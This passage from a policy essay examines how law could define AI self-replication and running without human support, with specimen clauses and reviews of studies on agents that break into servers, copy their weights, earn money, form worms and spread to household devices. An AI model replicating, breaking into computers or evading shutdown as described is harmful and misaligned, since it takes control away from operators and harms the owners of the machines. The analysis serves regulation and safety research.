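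A drafter could instead set a period, such as thirty days, so that the copy has to survive a monthly bill. But each run would cost a month's processor rental, and a developer would need many runs to estimate a success rate. An incident rule with such a period would also delay the report until the copy had lasted that long. A cheaper test is to switch off the original and everything else its operator controls, then see whether the copy still works. This takes minutes, and it checks whether the operator has lost the simplest way of stopping the system. How long a copy lasts can then affect how severe the consequences are.

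### All three elements or any one

Suppose a model has a 50% chance each of copying itself, acquiring resources and persisting in any run, and the three outcomes are independent. It would do all three in about one run out of eight and at least one in about seven out of eight. In practice the elements overlap, since a model needs access to another computer to copy itself there, but joining them with "and" rather than "or" could still determine whether a rule covers few models or most.

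A rule that required only one of the three elements would cover far too much. A purchasing agent acquires resources, a backup program makes copies, and a script that restarts after a power cut persists. Requiring all three in the form that Kinniment and colleagues describe would cover too little. It would exclude a model that could break into a server and install itself but could not earn money, although Palisade's open models have already broken into servers and installed themselves under laboratory conditions. Requiring proof of long survival would be even worse for a precautionary rule, because a test realistic enough to provide that proof would be risky to run.

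It is better to require all three, with a low threshold for each: a working copy, a computer that the system obtained for itself, and the ability to keep running without the original. Each requirement excludes cases that the other two would allow. Without the second, for example, the trigger would cover an agent that starts another instance on its operator's cluster.

### Whether permission belongs in the definition

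Cloud customers can run thousands of copies of the same software. An engineer sets a traffic level above which the system starts another instance, even with no one watching. If the software is an AI service, the new instance may contain the weights, the harness and everything else a replica needs.

One response is to limit the rule to copying without permission. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), an article by Stuart Russell and eight colleagues, refers to "unauthorized self-replication" in its introduction, but its proposed red line forbids AI systems to copy themselves autonomously, with no exception for permission. The article argues that a good red line should be clear, universal and aimed at obviously unacceptable conduct. If an unqualified ban covered automatic scaling, it would fail the last criterion, because automatic scaling is plainly acceptable.

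Permission can't be part of the definition of the ability to replicate. Palisade's researchers ordered the copying and controlled every machine involved. If replication meant only unauthorised replication, no authorised test could show that a model was capable of it, and a developer could dismiss any test result by pointing to the testers' consent. A statute should therefore define the ability in technical terms and add lack of permission only when it deals with incidents.

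It also has to settle whose permission counts. Under section 502, the permission that counts is that of the information's owner. That test works for a worm that alters a stranger's files, or a closed model that sends its own weights out of the developer's data centre, but it works badly for a rented server, which may hold no one's information until the agent puts its own there. The server's owner has usually agreed to the rental, and it is the agent's operator who has not agreed. Counting only the operator's permission would be just as bad, because a criminal who releases an agent to break into computers approves of every copy. A rule about incidents should therefore apply if either the operator or the person who controls the new computer has not consented.

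A blanket instruction to spread should not count as the operator's consent either. Engineers who set up automatic scaling normally fix a maximum number of instances and can shut them all down. The Shanghai researchers used a similar limit to measure overuse, counting attempts to run more than three instances.

No amendment to its permission test would make section 502 adequate as an AI statute. The section applies to a person who knowingly introduces a contaminant, so it can cover someone who releases a replicating agent on purpose, but it probably covers no one when an agent copies itself unexpectedly. The design requirement raises the same difficulty, because the invoice agent's makers designed it to chase debts. A model also may not count as a contaminant, because the section defines a computer program as instructions "and related data" but a contaminant as instructions alone, and a model's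 weights are numbers. The harness and installation scripts fit the definition much more easily, so a prosecutor would do better to rely on them.

A first offence that causes no injury to data or systems is a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in a county jail, or both. Owners who suffer loss can also sue. When access crosses borders, the section treats the person responsible as having accessed the computer in each jurisdiction. This provision is worth borrowing for chains like Palisade's. None of these provisions requires a developer to do anything before releasing a model.

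### A specimen clause and four cases

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any statute or bill. In the clause, "operator" means the person or organisation that puts the AI system to use.

> **Illustration**
>
> (1) An AI system *replicates* if it obtains another computer, real or virtual, and starts a working copy there that can keep running if the operator switches off the original. The system must choose and carry out these steps itself.
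>
> (2) A *working copy* is an agent that runs a model on the computer obtained and continues to follow the original's instructions or pursue its task. The model may differ from the original's and may come from any source.
>
> (3) Replication is *unauthorised* unless both the operator and the person entitled to control the other computer consented beforehand. The operator's consent counts only if it limits the number and location of copies and the operator can stop them all.
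>
> (4) A model is *capable of replication* if an agent built on it can do what paragraph (1) describes, with or without authorisation.

An ordinary cloud service that scales itself falls outside paragraph (1), because an engineer's rule, not a model, controls the scaling. If a company puts an agent in charge of scaling, as the Shanghai researchers did, paragraph (1) still does not apply while the agent stays on the company's own cluster, because it has not obtained another computer. The clause would therefore miss the agents in Shanghai that escaped a shrinking deployment by creating a new one on the same cluster. A legislature that wanted to cover such behaviour would need a separate rule on evading shutdown. If the agent may rent extra machines on the company's account, it can replicate, but the replication is authorised as long as the company has set limits and kept the means to stop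 every copy.

*Seeding the Singularity for A.I* (2019) explains that a worm spreads copies of itself and can operate independently of other files, whereas a virus copies itself into another program and depends on it. A classic worm runs no model and follows fixed code, so it does not meet paragraphs (1) and (2), and section 502 already deals with whoever released it. The clause does apply if a person sends out an AI agent to do the same thing, because the agent chooses its own steps and the owners of the computers it enters have not consented, whatever the sender wanted.

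When a closed model such as Claude installs an open one such as Qwen, it counts as replication if the Qwen agent carries on with Claude's instructions. It does not count if a customer merely asks Claude to set up a Qwen chatbot on a rented server, because the chatbot is a separate product. Paragraph (4) has a wider effect because renting a server and installing an agent is routine technical work. Many capable coding models could meet the definition, so it might not distinguish the dangerous ones. The Beijing phrase "similar or greater abilities" would narrow it, but testers would then have to compare the installed model with the original, and a developer could argue that a slightly weaker model did not count.

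The invoice agent rents a cloud server with the firm's money, downloads its open model and starts a second agent to chase the same debts. The replication is unauthorised because the firm did not agree to the rental, even though the cloud company did. An instruction to keep the invoicing service running by any means would not change this, because it sets no limit on copies. Section 502 would probably not apply, because the cloud company permitted the use of its computers and no person knowingly introduced a contaminant. But if the invoice agent used a closed model and copied only its harness, the second agent would call the model on the developer's servers and run none on the rented machine. The clause would then not cover it, and stopping it would be up to whichever of the firm, the cloud company or the developer noticed it first.

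## Deciding what counts as running without human support

Every AI system depends on people who built it, generate its electricity and own the machines it runs on, so a drafter has to decide which kinds of help count as human support. The specimen clause above deals with part of this through a test of whether a copy can keep running after the operator switches off the original. The drafter still has to decide whether people are supporting the copy if the operator's bank card pays for its server, or if a friend of the operator restarts it after every crash.

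### What people contribute

Building an agent's harness and giving the first instruction should not count as support, because almost every agent has had both. The builder can still have a large influence on what the agent does. In an experiment by Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026, *OpenLife*), six agents had to live within a budget. After the researchers removed a default instruction against self-preservation and replication, the agents' unprompted activity rose steeply, though other changes to the system may explain part of the rise. But this kind of influence doesn't keep an agent running, as paying its bills or restarting its server would.

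Financial law already makes a similar distinction. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that the argument in the American case over Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, was about running the service rather than writing its code. They ask who the operator is when an AI agent sets up and runs such a service itself.

Money and credentials should count as human support only while the person who supplied them can take them back. An operator can cancel a bank card or change a password, so an agent that relies on them needs the operator's continuing consent. But an operator who sends Bitcoin to a wallet whose key only the agent holds cannot take it back, so the money is as useful to the agent as money it earned.

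A person who approves some of an agent's steps provides human support if the agent cannot proceed without the approval and the person knows enough to refuse. *AESP* (2026), a design for keeping agents' payments within limits that people set, points out that having a human approve every call to an outside service would defeat the purpose of delegating. Operators will therefore ask for approval only at some steps, such as large payments.

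Repairs are a form of human support that is easy to overlook. The OpenLife researchers created accounts, fixed failures and made changes that the agents asked for, but did not direct the agents' daily behaviour. If an agent would have stopped at its first serious fault without an engineer, it depended on the engineer, even if the engineer never told it what to do.

A cloud company that rents a server to an agent it believes is a person does as much to keep the agent running as a sponsor would, but it has not chosen to support an AI system. If ordinary sales counted as human support, the rule would not cover an agent that bought everything it needed, which is one of the main cases it is meant to cover. Identity checks may prevent some sales to agents.

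People the agent hires or deceives need separate treatment because their help is evidence of the agent's ability. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites RentaHuman, a platform where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. If hired workers counted as human support, an agent could escape the rule by hiring people. Someone the agent tricks into completing an identity check is in much the same position as the owner of a computer it breaks into, since neither has agreed to keep the agent running.

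### Covering the running costs

Qu and colleagues' paper, from April 2026, gives a detailed account of how an agent could do without a sponsor. A self-sovereign agent, as they define it, has four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it carries out tasks without real-time human oversight.
- **Resource autonomy:** it obtains and spends enough to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move, copy or restart itself elsewhere, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
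- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its methods or tools as conditions change.

Qu and colleagues expect agents to acquire these properties in stages. An ordinary agent stops when its sponsor stops paying. An agent that covers its own costs no longer needs the sponsor, but the company hosting it can still switch it off. Once it can start new copies faster than others remove them, the line can survive the loss of any one copy. An agent that can also revise its own strategies and code has a better chance of surviving a change in a platform's rules or in the market.

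The agent earns money from freelance work, publishing or trading, receives it in a cryptocurrency wallet, and spends it on what it needs to run. It supports itself financially if its expected revenue over a chosen period covers the total cost of inference, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees, and failures and retries.

Suppose the invoice agent's copy leaves the firm and sells bookkeeping to other businesses. It runs a small open model on one rented A100 processor and pays for a stronger hosted model for difficult jobs. The rental prices below are within the range Air and colleagues give, and the other figures are assumptions.

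| Monthly item | Server at $1 an hour | Server at $1.50 an hour | Stolen server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,300 | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| Server | $720 | $1,080 | $0 |
| Hosted inference | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Tools | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Transaction fees | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Failures and retries | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Surplus or shortfall | +$210 | −$150 | +$930 |

A price difference of 50 cents an hour determines whether the copy can cover its costs. At the higher price, it could still run for six months if it started with $900. With a stolen server, it would need $370 a month to break even, and less if it stopped using the hosted model. The revenue test is therefore of little use for assessing agents that break into computers, as Palisade's did.

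Few agents have earned money on this scale. Qu and colleagues cite one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At that rate, it would make roughly $860 a month, enough to cover the cheaper server but not the other costs as well. They also cite a 2025 benchmark in which a leading agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of freelance projects. That figure predates the strongest current models, so it is weak evidence of what an agent could earn now.

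### Servers that buy servers

In September 2026, Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the same accounting with software that contains no AI model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes the fleet of servers they built, which share openly licensed videos and hold Bitcoin. Every twelve hours, each server checks its finances. If it has less than two days of hosting left, it sends its money to the richest server still running. If it has less than thirty days, it buys more time. If it could pay for a new server and still have about ninety days of funds, it rents one, installs its own code there, and passes on 40 per cent of its remaining Bitcoin.

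The researchers ran this code in a simulation, with a private Bitcoin network and an imitation of SporeStack, a company that sells hosting for cryptocurrency. In one run, the fleet started with €10,000 and had no income. It grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last one expired on day 153. In another run, a program paid the servers a simulated income, and the fleet kept roughly 40 to 80 servers running for 510 days, adding 268 and losing 190.

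The income run shows that the copying mechanism works when money is plentiful. The researchers set income at ten times the rent, partly because the simulated network lost about half of all payments. A real server would have to earn €3.27 a day from users, and its storage costs about ten times the commercial rate. The study does not establish how to get users to pay.

Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that the fleet needs no human operator after the first server, as long as income covers rent. A person still has to create the first wallet, rent the first server and supply the list of videos. Each server checks a code repository every minute and installs any change, so whoever controls the repository can rewrite or stop the whole fleet. A server that is shutting down and finds no other server running sends its money to the operator's wallet. The researchers plan to remove that wallet and let users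 vote on code changes, which would leave the operator with much less control.

### Agents with their own money

Agents that run language models have held real funds, but in the documented cases identifiable people were closely involved. One of the earliest was Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account, created by the AI researcher Andy Ayrey. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports that Truth Terminal received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. The sender of such a gift cannot take it back, but whether the money belongs to the agent in practice depends on who else holds the wallet's key.

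Hu and Rong mainly study Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched in December 2024. Each agent issued a cryptocurrency token and used the proceeds to rent computing on secure hardware, which hides the computation even from the machine's owner. An agent could produce offspring once its token reached a value of $500,000, but had to shut itself down if the token didn't reach that value in time. By May 2025, after five generations, only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

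*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper, cites Spore.fun as a case in which no human could stop the agents. Hu and Rong, who interviewed the core developers, report that the developers could shut down any agent at will with a kill switch. The developers also rewrote the launch procedure after automated traders ruined the early token sales. Hu and Rong's account is the better evidence, and on that account the agents were not independent, even though they had their own money.

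The OpenLife agents had less money and more help. None earned enough to keep going before a starting balance of $600 ran out, so the researchers began paying $15 a day. In the twelfth or thirteenth week, an agent called sami sold a book of essays to a stranger for $5, which Masumori and colleagues describe as the first income an agent earned on its own. The agent's blog post *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife) instead reports a $50 contract in the second week and a budget of $30 a day. Its spending total is exactly 79 times $30, so it was probably calculated from the budget rather than from actual bills. In both accounts, outside income covered a tiny part of the cost.

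Promotional claims go further than this evidence supports. The creator of the open-source agent Automaton, who goes by Sigil, says it needs no human operator but also reports buying more servers for Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service. COAI Research's *Position* calls the project's claim provocative. *VET Your Agent* (2025), a paper on verifying what agents do, concludes that today's "autonomous" agents remain under the control of whoever hosts them.

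### Three tests of independence

A statute could use one of three tests to decide whether a system runs without human support. A system would pass the hands-off test if no human has acted to support it since launch, the off-switch test if no human can stop it, and the withdrawal test if no human's withdrawal would end it.

The hands-off and withdrawal tests should count only people who knowingly help the system. If they also counted the staff of a power station, every system would be dependent. The withdrawal test should also treat the operator and everyone working for it as a single party. Otherwise a bank's payment software would count as independent, because it would keep running if any one employee resigned.

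People may be unable to change a system but still able to end it. In August 2026, the deployer of an agent on Solana, a public blockchain, permanently gave up the power to alter the agent's rules on the blockchain. But *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) explains that the operator still pays the fees, holds a key that the agent needs, and runs a program that produces a proof for every step. The agent stops if the operator stops doing these things.

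| System | Hands-off test | Off-switch test | Withdrawal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-funded servers, no-income run | Meets, if nobody updates the code | Fails: a code update reaches every server | Meets until the starting money runs out |
| Spore.fun agents | Fails: developers patched them | Fails: kill switch | Unclear: the original had savings, but later generations needed patches |
| OpenLife agents | Fails | Fails | Fails |
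| Solana agent | Unclear: the operator's programs may run unattended | Meets only if ending one's own help does not count as stopping it | Fails |
| Palisade's four-machine chain | Meets | Fails: the researchers ended it | Fails: the researchers supplied the machines |
| Invoice agent's copy, paid for by the firm | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| The same copy, earning its own rent | Meets | Fails: the cloud company can close the account | Meets |

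The hands-off test gives too much weight to small acts of human help. A single bug fix would make an otherwise independent agent count as supported. Yet Palisade's chain counts as independent, even though the researchers controlled every machine it used.

The off-switch test has the opposite fault, since almost no system on a rented server can meet it. A company that issues a digital currency may also be able to stop an agent by freezing its money. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, which issue tokens tied to the dollar, already freeze some tokens at the request of sanctions authorities. In an emergency it is vital to know whether anyone can stop a system, but that depends on the skill and powers of the people trying as well as on the system.

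In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine an agent that covers its own costs on a blockchain and keeps trading after its owner dies. While the owner is alive and holds a working key, the agent fails the off-switch test. It can pass that test the day the owner dies, even though its software has not changed. Under the withdrawal test, the agent counts as independent once it can cover its own costs, while the owner can still shut it down. A rule meant to prevent loss of control should apply at that earlier point, so the withdrawal test is the best of the three.

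### Adding a nominal human

An operator who wants to avoid the rule will try to make the system look supported. Under the hands-off test, the operator can do this cheaply by paying someone to press "approve" once a week, because the system then no longer runs without a human act. A drafter could count only approvals that the agent needs and the person might refuse, but a regulator would then have to investigate how carefully the person reviews each request.

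An operator could game the off-switch test by giving an employee a button that stops only the original and none of its copies, or by ordering the employee never to press it. The regulator should have the employee demonstrate stopping every copy within a set time. A demonstration is harder to fake than a job title, although the operator could leave some copies out of it.

The agent might even invent the nominal human. Hu and Fangting test a fictional rule that every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a named heir. In their final scenario, the agent buys identity credentials, hires people to pass biometric checks, and registers an owner who does not exist. The scenario is speculative, but it shows why a regulator should not accept a name in a register as proof of human support.

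Under the withdrawal test, the operator can name a sponsor who pays the monthly bill while the agent keeps enough savings to pay it itself. The regulator can expose this by removing the sponsor. It need not wait a month for the result, because it can compare the agent's remaining money and income with its next bills. The specimen clause could therefore continue:

> **Illustration**
>
> (5) An AI system *runs without human support* if it could keep running for thirty days after the operator, and everyone else who knowingly helps it, stopped helping. Money that only the system controls does not count as help. People the system hires or deceives, and businesses that serve it as an ordinary customer, do not count as helpers.

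At $1 an hour, the bookkeeping copy in the example above meets this paragraph on its own revenue. At $1.50 an hour, it needs savings to cover the $150 shortfall, so it meets the paragraph if it has $900 in its own wallet, but not if the $900 is in the firm's bank account. Whoever launched it may still be liable for what it does. An operator could stay outside the paragraph by making every copy stop unless a named person renews a key each month. This would not be an evasion as long as the agent cannot renew the key itself or hire someone else to do it.

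## Testing whether a model can replicate

Paragraph (4) of the specimen clause depends on whether an agent built on a model can copy itself, which a regulator can find out only by testing. No responsible researcher would run the most direct test, which is to tell an agent to spread across the internet and then count the copies. Published tests make the task safer, and usually easier, by testing one step at a time or by giving the agent target machines with planted weaknesses. How much a regulator can learn from a result depends on which difficulties the researchers removed.

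### RepliBench and the separate steps

AISI's *RepliBench*, which Black, Stickland and colleagues published in April 2025, divides the four parts of replication into 86 tasks in 20 families. The researchers tested five leading models of the time on these tasks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, but it did so on the hardest tasks in only nine families. These scores are generous because they use pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds. A model that completes a task in 7 per cent of its tries has a pass@10 of about 52 per cent, if the tries are independent.

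Besides renting servers, the models could write programs that spread themselves and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They did worst at the identity check and at setting up agents that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

A model that fails the identity check for opening its own account could still break into a computer or use an account its operator already holds, so failing the check is not enough reason for a regulator to clear it.

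AISI's caution about models that pass each step separately also applies to a later trend that Air and colleagues cite. AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but a score of 60 per cent on a set of tasks is not a 60 per cent chance of replicating. A model with an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each of the four parts would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. A model that scored 80 per cent on three parts and zero on the fourth would also average 60 per cent, but it would never replicate.

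### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process, but the agents did not have to obtain a computer themselves. In December 2024 the researchers reported that agents built on two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, had produced a separate, running copy of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials respectively. Their second study, in March 2025, tested 32 AI systems, and 11 succeeded. Some of those 11 used models with as few as 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), small enough to run on a personal computer.

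Air and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70 per cent of runs with only a simple harness. A year later, in Palisade's tests, a newer and much larger Qwen model copied itself in 19 per cent of runs. The older model had an easier task because it already had access to the target machine, while the newer one had to break in.

Under the specimen clause, the Fudan agents did not replicate, because they did not obtain a computer for themselves. Their task was close to a routine installation, which an engineer could automate with an ordinary script. But the results show that by early 2025 some open models could install themselves without help, so legislators can't count on installation alone as a barrier to replication.

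The Fudan researchers regarded replication as a line that AI systems had already crossed, but a month after their second study, AISI reported no credible threat. The Fudan researchers had asked whether an agent could copy itself on a machine it could already use, whereas AISI asked whether it could manage everything that replication in the outside world would require.

### Palisade's full chain

Palisade's May 2026 experiment also tested whether models could break into the target system. Across more than 1,000 runs, Air and colleagues varied the model, the prompt wording and the target's weakness. They tracked eight milestones, from finding the target's web application to getting an answer from the new copy of the model, so their results show where each model failed.

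The table gives the results for the first target in each series. The Claude models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy | Working copies, counting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) | 29 of 40 |
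| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) | 4 of 31 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) | 16 of 59 |

All three Claude releases took control of the target in nearly every run, so the rise from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months came from better installation. Opus 4 moved the weights to the target in only 8 of its 36 runs. Opus 4.5 usually moved them, and it started the inference software in 26 runs, but only 6 of those installations answered a request. Opus 4.6 got 29 of 34 installations to answer.

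This matters for OpenAI's framework, which seems to cover replication by hacking only through its cybersecurity thresholds. A test of hacking alone on Palisade's target would have scored the three Claude releases about the same, although the latest was more than ten times as likely as the earliest to leave a working copy behind.

OpenAI's models improved later and by less. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in the 132 runs where they did not refuse. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, produced 12 in 36 such runs, but it refused in another 46, so it succeeded in 12 of 82 runs overall.

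Refusal rates varied widely between targets. The larger Qwen model refused 62 per cent of the time on the first target, never on the second and 78 per cent of the time on the third. A developer who relied on refusals to keep a model below a threshold would find it hard to establish how often the model refuses.

The samples are small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of 22 to 48 per cent by the method Air and colleagues use for their error bars. The larger Qwen model's range is roughly 10 to 33 per cent. The ranges overlap, so there is only weak evidence that the smaller model is better at this task.

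Comparisons between Claude and Qwen are even weaker, because the harnesses differed. A Claude agent did the whole job in one session, while a Qwen agent had to start a second agent to do the copying, to avoid filling its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). In half of the larger Qwen model's successful break-ins, the second agent never started. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to full context windows and timed-out transfers, and they did not tune the harness for any model. A better harness might therefore raise the Qwen success rates considerably without any change to the weights.

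Palisade also tested whether a copy could make another copy. The three-continent chain proves that it can, but one chain can't establish how often it would. The runs in containers give a better idea. In those runs, the researchers saved a copy of each successful installation and used it to start further runs against a new target. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 per cent of runs at the first target, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. Multiplying these rates gives about one chance in 900 of making three hops in a row with a single try at each, excluding refusals.

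A real agent could try again after a failure or attack several machines at once, so its chances would be better than this estimate. The estimate is still useful because readers could easily mistake the three-continent chain for a typical result.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

Palisade's agents had easy targets and knew where to look. A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) gave their agent less help in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built an isolated virtual network of 33 machines to resemble a company's, with Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They gave the machines a range of weaknesses common in real networks. An agent started on one machine and had to find the others, work out how to break into them and install copies of itself.

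The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without directing the agent. On average it found 31.3 weaknesses, gained control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the 33-machine network. The copies made further copies, for an average of five generations and a maximum of seven. Guan and colleagues state that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70 per cent. Their figure seems to be 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses found.

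A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop it by patching the flaws it depends on. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, relied on a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. The AI worm devised an attack for each machine. It also read security notices while it ran and used them to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended.

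It did this with an open model small enough to run on a single GPU. Earlier evaluations, including *RepliBench*, had suggested that models of this size were too weak for such work. Guan and colleagues think the models reasoned well enough but lacked information, so they built an elaborate harness to supply it. The harness splits each decision among several calls to the model, keeps a record of discoveries, and provides hacking guidance when the agent needs it. The ability they measured therefore depends on the harness as much as on the model. A developer who tested the same model with a plain harness might have honestly reported that it could not do this.

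The worm's design also reveals a gap in paragraph (2) of the specimen clause. The worm installs a full copy of the model on each captured machine that has a GPU. On a machine without one, it installs only the agent, which sends its queries to the nearest captured GPU. Such an agent runs no model "on the computer obtained", so paragraph (2) would not count it as a working copy. The clause excluded agents that call a remote model because a provider can cut them off by closing an account. Here the remote model runs on another captured computer, so there is no provider to cut the agent off. The paragraph should cover an agent whose model runs on any computer the system obtained.

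Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding and built in features to contain it, so the results are a poor guide to how long it would last in a network whose owners were looking for it. Outsiders also cannot easily check the work, because the researchers have withheld parts of the harness and are still arranging access for vetted researchers. Withholding them was the right decision, but it means that a court or regulator would have to take the main result largely on trust.

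### Spreading to cheap devices

The worm still needed some machines with GPUs, which few households or small businesses own. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Zhou and Freeman reported experiments at Anthropic on whether a replicating system could work without GPUs. They warned that small models may be months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

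One experiment tested whether Android TV boxes can run a useful model. The researchers bought 15 boxes at about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them, because no single box had enough memory to hold it. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 500-token reply takes about 21 minutes. The researchers set up the boxes themselves, as 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) points out, so the experiment tested the hardware and not the model's ability to spread.

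Another experiment tested whether an agent using Qwen3.5-9B could install a different small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, including a small hobbyist board and a computer with a powerful gaming processor. It succeeded on eight. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, adds that when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. A test that stops at the first copy could therefore underestimate what later copies can do with the notes they inherit.

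The test that came closest to replication ran on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall. The researchers started a worm on one of them and told it to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. Of the open models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models completed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

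Four successes in five trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 38 and 96 per cent. The experiment also differed from real replication in two ways that Zhou and Freeman acknowledge, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so the result is an upper bound on success against real ones. They were also too small to run GLM-5.2, which stayed on a separate server throughout.

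The model that spread to the devices had 8 billion parameters and relied on GLM-5.2, running on a server elsewhere, for its reasoning. The researchers could have ended the outbreak by switching off that server. This was not replication under the test in paragraph (1) of the specimen clause, which is whether a copy can keep running without the original. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the researchers' concession: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

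Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system project, went further, objecting that Anthropic's own testing software had launched the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the targets were unprotected. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote in a post that Nolan quotes, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register* raised similar points. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic. The Dispute Index reports that he took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

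Kurtzer is right about the headline, since the copies depended on a larger model elsewhere. His complaint that the agents were following orders is less persuasive, because every test of capability starts with an instruction, and a criminal who released such a worm would give it one too. The open port did let the experiment skip the break-in, but Palisade's agents and the adaptive worm had already shown that open models can break into weakly protected machines. No one has shown a single system that breaks into cheap devices and then runs entirely on them.

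A small experiment by Saxton gives some idea of how far the weakest hardware falls short. He ran a Google model with 1 billion parameters on the inexpensive computer that controls part of his house, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices. It followed the rules, but it also tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. The experiment proves little because it covered one very small model on one evening, but a worm confined to a single device of this kind would be using a model of about that quality.

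A worm that pooled many devices could use a better model, but it would be slower. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about ten in the ten days that companies typically take to detect an intruder. That is slower than a conventional worm, but households don't usually have anyone watching their television's network traffic. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' calculation that a network of two million hijacked devices, the size the Kimwolf botnet reached, could run about 133,000 copies of the model with the combined output of about 40 H100 processors. Anyone could rent that much computing power cheaply, so the reason to worry is that so many devices would be hard to switch off.

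### The year-end projection

Zhou and Freeman projected that a small model would match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their historical rate. They called this a rough estimate. As of early December, no one appears to have published a result in which a small model completed the device test, though the projected date had not yet passed.

The significance of the October projection depends on how "small model" is defined. Zhou and Freeman mean a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer. Qwen3.6-27B is within that limit, and it had already copied itself end to end in Palisade's May experiment, on servers with suitable GPUs. The October projection is about a different test, in which the agent has to cope with eight unfamiliar, low-powered devices.

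If the projection is met, the directing model might be small enough to travel with the worm, which would remove one of the critics' objections. The worm would still need about fifteen boxes that stay connected to run a model of the size that Anthropic used. Zhou and Freeman say only that small replicators may be possible "soon after" a model reaches that level. A legislature should not treat the end of 2026 as the date when household devices become hosts for AI worms.

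### From the laboratory to real networks

The experiments differ from real conditions most in how the agent finds a machine and how well that machine is defended. Palisade's agents knew the target's address, and its login details were stored where a successful intruder could find them. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real web applications rarely expose such details, so an intruder would normally need further steps to take over the machine. Their targets also had no firewall for web traffic, no limit on repeated attempts and no software watching for intruders. The adaptive worm searched for its own targets, but in a network of 33 machines that its makers had filled with weaknesses.

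Events in July 2026 suggest that the break-in is the part that carries over best to the real world. That month, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that its models had compromised real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the prompt had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner had left the test environment connected. The models treated real computers as part of the exercise. They were running without the extra safeguards on Anthropic's public products, so the episode is better evidence of what the models could do than of what customers would see.

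In this episode, Anthropic's models carried on with a real attack after their testers had told them it was simulated. Some models in the *RepliBench* runs declined to continue because they recognised a simulation. A regulator cannot infer from either behaviour what the model would have done had it understood its situation correctly.

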